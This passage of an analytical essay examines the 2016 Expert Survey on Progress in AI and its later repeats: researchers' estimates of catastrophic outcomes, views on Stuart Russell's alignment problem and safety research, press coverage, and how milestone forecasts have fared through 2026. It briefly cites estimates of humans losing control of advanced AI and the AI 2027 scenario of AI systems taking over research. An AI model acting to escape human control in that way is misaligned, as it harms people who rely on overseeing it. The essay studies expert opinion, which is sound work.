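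Difficulty doesn't explain the low value, since only a third of respondents thought the problem harder than others. The word "today" may explain some of it. A researcher could expect the problem to become serious when machines are much more capable, and think little can be done until then. It was also easier for her to call the problem important than to call it more valuable than other problems in AI, since the second answer meant ranking it above what she and her colleagues were working on.

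A respondent could also have sincerely ticked "very important" without fearing a catastrophe. She might have cared only about the problems caused by ordinary programs with badly specified goals. For example, a system that recommends videos might maximise viewing time and fill people's screens with things they later regret watching.

### Could the excerpt have swayed the answers?

Respondents read Russell's argument without any counterargument. The question named him, and many of them would have known that he co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In the excerpt, Russell also rejected a common caricature, that the fear is about machines becoming conscious, before respondents could raise it.

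In *Through a Glass Darkly*, his 2023 look back at the survey, Alexander argued that most people don't have well-thought-out answers to most questions. They form an opinion on the spot, and small differences in wording can change it. In a 2010 poll he cited, more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than that of "homosexuals". He was trying to explain the inconsistent dates, but the paragraph of argument in the risk question should sway people more than a synonym does. The team could have measured the effect by showing some respondents a rebuttal, or no argument at all, but AI Impacts lists only one version of the question.

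The excerpt can't explain the 5% for extremely bad outcomes, because the question about outcomes came earlier in the questionnaire. The questions about an intelligence explosion came before that one, so some respondents may have had that argument in mind when they answered it. Any effect of the excerpt on answers about Russell's problem was also limited, since most respondents went on to call work on the problem less valuable than other work.

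In a later British survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers had to name their biggest worry. Only 3% chose out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% chose malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. This is consistent with the 2016 answers, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster decades away can still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. But it suggests that few researchers would have brought up Russell's problem themselves.

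### How much safety research?

The last question on the subject was about AI safety research in general, which the team defined as any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. The examples were work on making machine learning easier to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), and policy research on maximising AI's public benefits.

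Respondents then said how much society should prioritise such research compared with now. Five percent chose "much less", 6% "less", 41% "about the same", 35% "more" and 12% "much more". The paper's text gives totals of 48% for the two "more" answers and 12% for the two "less" answers, but the rounded figures in its table add up to 47% and 11%.

Few researchers would object to all four examples. An engineer who thought talk of extinction absurd but wanted better checks on the software in self-driving cars could answer "more". The fourth example isn't about reducing risk. Nearly half of the respondents wanted more of something on this list, but the answers don't show how many wanted more research on existential risk.

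Respondents also didn't have to say what society should do less of, and the team didn't tell them how much safety research existed. When the team asked about Russell's problem, it had respondents compare the work with other problems in AI, and support for doing more fell from nearly half to about 8%. The narrower subject must account for some of that fall, but the comparison probably accounts for a good deal of it too.

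The paper nevertheless lists as a key finding that "Society should prioritize research aimed at minimizing the potential risks of AI". This turns an opinion held by only 48% of respondents into a recommendation, although those who wanted more safety research did outnumber those who wanted less by four to one.

### Coverage in the press

Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, ranked *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* sixteenth among the most discussed articles of 2017. Most of the attention went to dates and jobs, understandably, since the paper's abstract gives dates by which AI could drive trucks, work as a surgeon and write bestselling novels, and doesn't mention risk. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* describes 23 articles and posts in a line or two each, and only seven of the descriptions mention harm or whether AI's overall impact would be good or bad.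 Newsweek discussed a universal basic income, the BBC described robots that fold clothes, and a translation industry site picked out the forecast for translators.

The press often got the dates slightly wrong as well. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* reported that robots would perform most surgery by 2053, but the respondents had only given machines an even chance of being *able* to replace surgeons by then.

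Journalists who reported the 5% usually described it as low, according to AI Impacts. The Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma treated it as fairly good news, and New Scientist found it less alarming than the other social effects. TechRepublic and Axios put more weight on the danger. Whether 5% is low depends on how bad the outcome would be, and no regulator would license a reactor with a 5% chance of melting down.

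Some of the sceptical coverage was about the dates. MIT Technology Review suggested that a prediction of "40 years" is suspicious because that is roughly when the person making it will retire. AI Impacts looked for evidence of this in the data and found none. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a post on the blog of the Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejected both the survey's date of about 2060 for human-level AI and Elon Musk's reply that it would arrive between 2030 and 2040. Its author thought it obvious that computers "of the kind we have now" would never write good poems, do philosophy or understand mathematics.

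### One set of answers, two readings

Each side could quote the survey on risk without misreporting anything.

| Subject | Figures that suggest concern | Figures that suggest calm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run impact | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" | Median of 20% for "extremely good" |
| Intelligence explosion argument | 50% thought it at least about as likely right as wrong | 50% thought it unlikely to be right |
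| Russell's problem | 70% called it at least moderately important | 5% put it among the most important in the field |
| Working on that problem today | 36% thought it at least as valuable as other work | 63% thought it less valuable |
| Safety research | 47% wanted more | 52% wanted the same or less |

Grace mostly chose figures from the middle column. In her June 2017 post, she wrote that there was "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". As evidence, she cited the answers on the importance of Russell's problem, the third of respondents who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems, the median of 5%, and the nearly half who wanted more safety research. She had wondered whether the researchers who spoke publicly about AI risk were a loud minority or the visible part of a larger group, and she thought the survey supported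 the second explanation.

Her figures are right, but she overstates the result when she says "premises and conclusions". Respondents judged Russell's argument as a whole, not premise by premise. Only 29% clearly accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is a premise of some arguments about AI risk but not of Russell's. If one conclusion of these arguments is that people should work on the problem now, most respondents rejected it.

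Alexander used both columns to conclude that between a large minority and a small majority of experts accepted the arguments about AI risk and thought them worth investigating, but that very few considered the matter urgent. He wrote that anyone who still said real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research was "just empirically wrong", though he admitted that those who wanted more safety research were not yet a majority. He offered an optimistic interpretation, that experts expect things to be all right, and a pessimistic one, that they accept the reasons for concern but aren't concerned. He compared the second to people who agree that the poor need food more than they need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries. At the end of the post he disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.

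His interpretation fits the answers better than Grace's, but he made two mistakes in support of it. He gave the median for a neutral outcome as 40%, when it was 20%. The paper's text mentions only the other four medians, which add up to 60%, so he probably subtracted them from 100%. The error greatly overstates how likely researchers thought a neutral outcome was, and it undermines his own observation that the results resembled those of the Oxford TOP100 group, whose mean for a neutral outcome was 19%.

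He also estimated that 14% of experts believed hostile, superintelligent AI might arrive soon, and asked why only 5% put Russell's problem among the most important in the field. He multiplied three shares to get the 14%: 50% who saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, 40% who accepted the explosion argument, and 70% who accepted Russell's argument. The first share is too high because he took it from the aggregate forecast. The median respondent who gave a probability for the next ten years said 1%. The multiplication also assumes the three opinions are unrelated, which he acknowledged he couldn't check. The gap he was trying to explain between 14% and 5% may therefore not exist, although the contrast between importance and present value doesn't depend on this estimate.

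### What respondents thought the worriers had misunderstood

The survey's more direct evidence for the sceptics attracted less attention. The team asked 118 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Most thought they were largely due to that, Grace (2017) reported that September. She pointed out that these respondents could still have concerns of their own.

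Seventy-four of the respondents described the most important misunderstandings. The most common complaint, from 13 people, was that the public underestimates how far away general AI is at the present rate of progress. Ten said that people overrate what current systems can do, and nine said that people underestimate the distance to systems that can handle open-ended tasks. Another 11 objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Only two thought that people overestimate the distance to strong AI.

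Grace took the first three complaints as versions of the same view, that current programs succeed on a few well-specified problems but fail on slight variations of them. She thought it would be "truly shocking" if she knew the state of the art better than the people who worked on it, and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she might have thought. She saw less reason to defer to them on social questions such as unemployment.

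She also suspected that some respondents had misjudged what the worried people believed. Her impression was that many AI researchers take it for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they assume anyone who is worried expects it soon. The question's wording was also ambiguous. "People's concerns" covers both Russell's point about optimisation and newspaper stories about killer robots, and a respondent could think the people worried about killer robots were confused without disagreeing with Russell.

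Grace didn't regard her respondents as reliable forecasters either. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, she described their guesses about when machines would take over various jobs as only weak evidence. She still defended the questions about risk in the *FAQ*, arguing that the answers disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about the risks. If true, that claim would be a strong reason for the public to relax.

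That defence didn't satisfy Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the nearly identical 2023 survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and distracted people from more urgent problems. Applied to the 2016 survey, his complaint about the mechanism would be fair for the question on long-run impact, because a respondent who answered 5% could have been thinking of a war, a dictatorship or a runaway machine. Russell's excerpt did describe a mechanism, but the team didn't ask how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

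## How the answers and the forecasts have held up

Machine learning researchers answered versions of the 2016 questionnaire again in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table compares the first three of these repeats with the original. The dates are for a 50% chance, and the last two rows give the median answers about the long-run impact of HLMI.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
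| Respondents | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | – | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely good" outcome | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

### The dates

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 296 of those who replied gave usable forecasts. They loosened the definition of HLMI, so that machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. When they analysed both surveys in the same way, the forecast date moved from 2058 to 2060, even though an easier milestone should have an earlier date.

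Researchers may have become more pessimistic, or, like many of Walsh's experts, they may have skimmed the definition and given a date for human-level AI as they already imagined it. Answers from the 49 people who could be matched to 2016 slightly support the first explanation. These people saw the original definition both times, and their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though in such a small group that could be chance. But the 2019 respondents were more optimistic about at least one task. They expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, while the team calculated a date of 2059 from the 2016 answers.

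Grace's team kept the original definition in 2022, and the forecast for human-level AI was 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. In a survey fourteen months later, the forecast was 2047. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Grace's team had also recruited from four more publication venues, but this had little effect on the answers.

Distant dates moved much more than near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 narrow tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and full automation by 48. Between 2016 and 2023, HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared moved later. Some had to move because their 2016 dates had passed before any machine could do them. Still, people who worked out their HLMI date from the tasks it requires would be unlikely to have moved it earlier while most of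 those tasks moved later.

The gap between HLMI and full automation persisted, at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Both questions were about feasibility alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, instead describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay if the questions had covered deployment. Answers also continued to differ depending on whether people were asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, people who gave years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

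### The answers about harm

The median probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three surveys by Grace's team. However, the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halved after 2016.

Opinion about safety work changed more. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from just under half in 2016. The share who rated Russell's problem at least "very important" rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from a third to 57%. Even so, respondents did not generally think the problem was more valuable to work on today than others. The median answers about an intelligence explosion stayed the same, except that the chance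 of vastly better machines within 30 years of HLMI rose from 50% to 60%.

Grace's team also began to ask directly about extinction, giving different versions of the question to random groups. In 2023 one group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean answer was 16% and the median 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Their answers should have been lower, since that is only one of the ways it could happen, but the mean was 19% and the median 10%. With 1,321 people in the first group and 661 in the second, the difference in means is unlikely to be chance, and naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to believe.

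The question format also affected the answers. The same people had also answered the older question, which divides 100 points among five outcomes, and they gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9%. That question uses extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so someone who gives extinction 16% can't consistently give "extremely bad" only 9%, unless she expects AI to kill everyone before it reaches HLMI. The Oxford survey and the 2016 survey both used the older format. Their figures might have been higher with a direct question, though nobody knows which format comes closer to what people believe.

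### Other experts

Specialists in other fields, and people chosen for their forecasting records, have given lower figures. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The same year, researchers in computational linguistics were asked whether decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed, but only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part.

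Interviews may explain some of the disagreement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the 2016 survey, half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be right. The 25 researchers were not a random sample, so comparing the two results doesn't show how far opinion has moved.

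Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This may be because people inside the companies know more about what the newest systems can do, or because people who expect explosive growth go to work where they think it will happen. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, and the reason is similarly unclear. Thinking about the risk may have worried them, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

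The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

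In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is earlier than the date would be without that assumption. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, her overall chance for 2050 is 40%. With the panel's median figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The panel's 2026 forecast is therefore later than the one conference authors gave for HLMI in 2023, although HLMI includes physical work and sets a stricter limit on cost. Part of the difference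 may come from the question's wording, because most of a panel might take some years to agree that AGI exists.

### Ten milestones

Many of the dates that the 2016 survey forecast for narrow tasks have now passed. The forecasts were for when a leading lab could build a system to do each task within a year, so a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged all 32 milestones in February 2023. He counted a task as feasible if a lab had publicly achieved it within a year of the date in question. The table uses his verdicts for outcomes up to then and the aggregate 50% dates for the forecasts.

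| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Outcome | AI was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 3 years (2019) | Not by February 2023 | Slower |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (early 2020) | Feasible by 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.6 years (early 2022) | Not by February 2023 | Slower |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft 2 | 6 years (2022) | Not by February 2023 | Probably slower |
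| Translate like a bilingual amateur | 8 years (2024) | Not by February 2023, but since | About on time |
| Write simple Python code | 8.2 years (2024) | Feasible by February 2023 | Faster |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 years (early 2026) | Not by February 2023, but since | Faster |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 years (2049) | Not yet due | – |
| Match the best Putnam competitors | 33.8 years (2050) | Feasible by 2026 at the latest | Over 20 years faster |
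| Prove publishable theorems | 43.4 years (2059) | Feasible by 2026 at the latest | Over 30 years faster |

Poker is a fairly clear success for the forecasters. In July 2019, half a year before the forecast date, a program built by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook beat elite professionals at six-player poker. StarCraft is harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in October 2019, but it read the game's data directly, and the milestone required playing from a video of the screen. DeepMind could perhaps have met that requirement within a year if it had tried, in which case the task was feasible on time.

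Levermore's judgment that AI could not yet write the history essay looks harsh, since ChatGPT had already been available for three months. If he was wrong, AI reached this milestone about three years earlier than forecast.

The errors in mathematics are much larger. In September 2026 AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The 2016 milestone also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, which solving known problems doesn't demonstrate, but this reservation is small compared with an error of more than 30 years.

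The Putnam is a mathematics competition for university students, with hard problems that have known answers. Todd reports that by September 2026 AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that also have known answers. A lab whose AI could do this, and could solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, could certainly build a system to match the best Putnam competitors.

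Later respondents did no better at forecasting progress in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems within 22 years and of solving a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by 2050. According to Todd, when Grace's team repeated the survey in December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for the second task. AI appears to have solved such a problem less than two years later.

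The 2023 respondents also got the order of milestones wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. The mathematics became feasible in about 2026, so a 20-year gap would have required AI to be able to write a bestseller in about 2006.

### How good was the score?

Levermore also calculated a Brier score for the 2016 forecasts, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives 90% to something that happens, her squared gap is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If she gives it 10%, the squared gap is 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

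He used the median answers of the respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years. Six and a half years had passed, but he used their probabilities for five and a half years because a system for a feasible task may take a year to build. He rounded these down to the nearest probability in the question. For example, if the median answers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted the forecast as 10%.

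Levermore put the score at 0.21 in one version of his post and 0.19 in another. He then recalculated it as if respondents had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, or to arrive one and a half times as soon. Both changes made the score worse, to about 0.27 and 0.29 in the first version. He judged that the experts had done "a fairly good job".

A much cruder forecast would have scored nearly as well as the respondents did. By Levermore's count, ten of the 32 milestones had happened, and the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. Someone who knew only that about nine would happen, and gave every milestone the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The respondents were good at predicting how many milestones AI would reach, but by this measure their opinions about which ones added almost nothing to their accuracy.

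Levermore thought the researchers did know something about which areas would advance fastest, because the score rose to 0.31 when he reassigned their forecasts to the milestones at random. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible reassignments, calculated from his table, is 0.27. Random reassignment is also an easy baseline to beat, because it gives high probabilities to the wrong tasks, which a forecaster who gives every task 28% avoids.

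AI advanced faster than respondents expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics, as Levermore also noted. AI did not achieve in time four tasks that respondents had thought at least 50% likely: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. It did achieve six tasks that counted as only 10% likely, and these account for more than 70% of the total error. Five of the six involve language or code, such as transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and writing Python, and the sixth is generating video from a photograph.

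The exact score deserves little weight. If he had counted the history essay as feasible, the score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24, a change as large as some of the differences he drew conclusions from. His rounding matters less than he feared, since drawing straight lines between the respondents' probabilities instead gives 0.22.

### More recent forecasts

Todd's October 2026 article scores forecasts about the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

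In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel's forecast looks far better than the conference authors' 2054, though it also counts substantial help, which is easier than solving a problem.

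Forecasts could go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

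Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Todd expected the leading AI companies' revenue to reach an annual rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, and now thinks that may have been too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

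The claim in Todd's title that "almost everyone underestimated it" holds best for benchmarks and mathematics. It also covers 18 months in which progress sped up. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the slower one. Forecasting this way would have worked well if progress had slowed.

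### From narrow tasks to HLMI and harm

An error of 30 years in a mathematics forecast does not mean that HLMI will arrive 30 years early. If the last task machines master is physical, faster progress in mathematics will bring HLMI sooner only to the extent that it also speeds up robotics. In that case, the slow progress on laundry is more relevant to the timing of HLMI than the Millennium Prize problem.

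The 2016 respondents expected machines to prove publishable theorems only two years before HLMI. The 2023 respondents left the same gap, with theorems in 2045 and HLMI in 2047, but expected machines to be able to wire a new home by about 2040. Machines can now prove publishable theorems, but they still can't do several tasks that the respondents thought easy. This removes one reason for the respondents' late HLMI date and should move an estimate of HLMI somewhat earlier. It also shows that they misjudged which tasks are hard for machines, which makes any date they based on that judgment less reliable.

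Respondents were roughly right about how many narrow tasks AI would be able to do within about six years, but that doesn't make their distant dates reliable. Their worst errors so far were on forecasts of more than 30 years, the same range as their dates for HLMI. Levermore warned that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to longer periods.

None of these outcomes tests the answers about harm, because those answers were conditional on HLMI, which doesn't exist yet. A machine's success at Python or poker also has no bearing on whether its goals would match human values. Even the arrival of HLMI would not settle whether 5% was the right figure, since a good outcome would be compatible with a risk of either 5% or 50%.

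### Etzioni's 25-year mark

None of the 80 AAAI fellows who responded expected superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without it. Six chose 10 to 25 years, a forecast that stays open until March 2041. Another 54 chose "more than 25 years," which can't be confirmed before then, and the remaining 20 chose "never," which no future date could confirm.

Forecasters in 2026 disagree more sharply than the fellows did about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2041. The Forecasting Research Institute's median figures put the chance of AGI by then at slightly less than one in four. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which covers practically every field, must be even less likely. A typical member of that panel would therefore give Etzioni the same answer as most of the fellows did.

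At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that all of them expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Such a system would not automatically surpass people at everything else, but if it arrived in 2027, it would have 14 years to do so before Etzioni's mark. Prediction markets fall between the two groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s.
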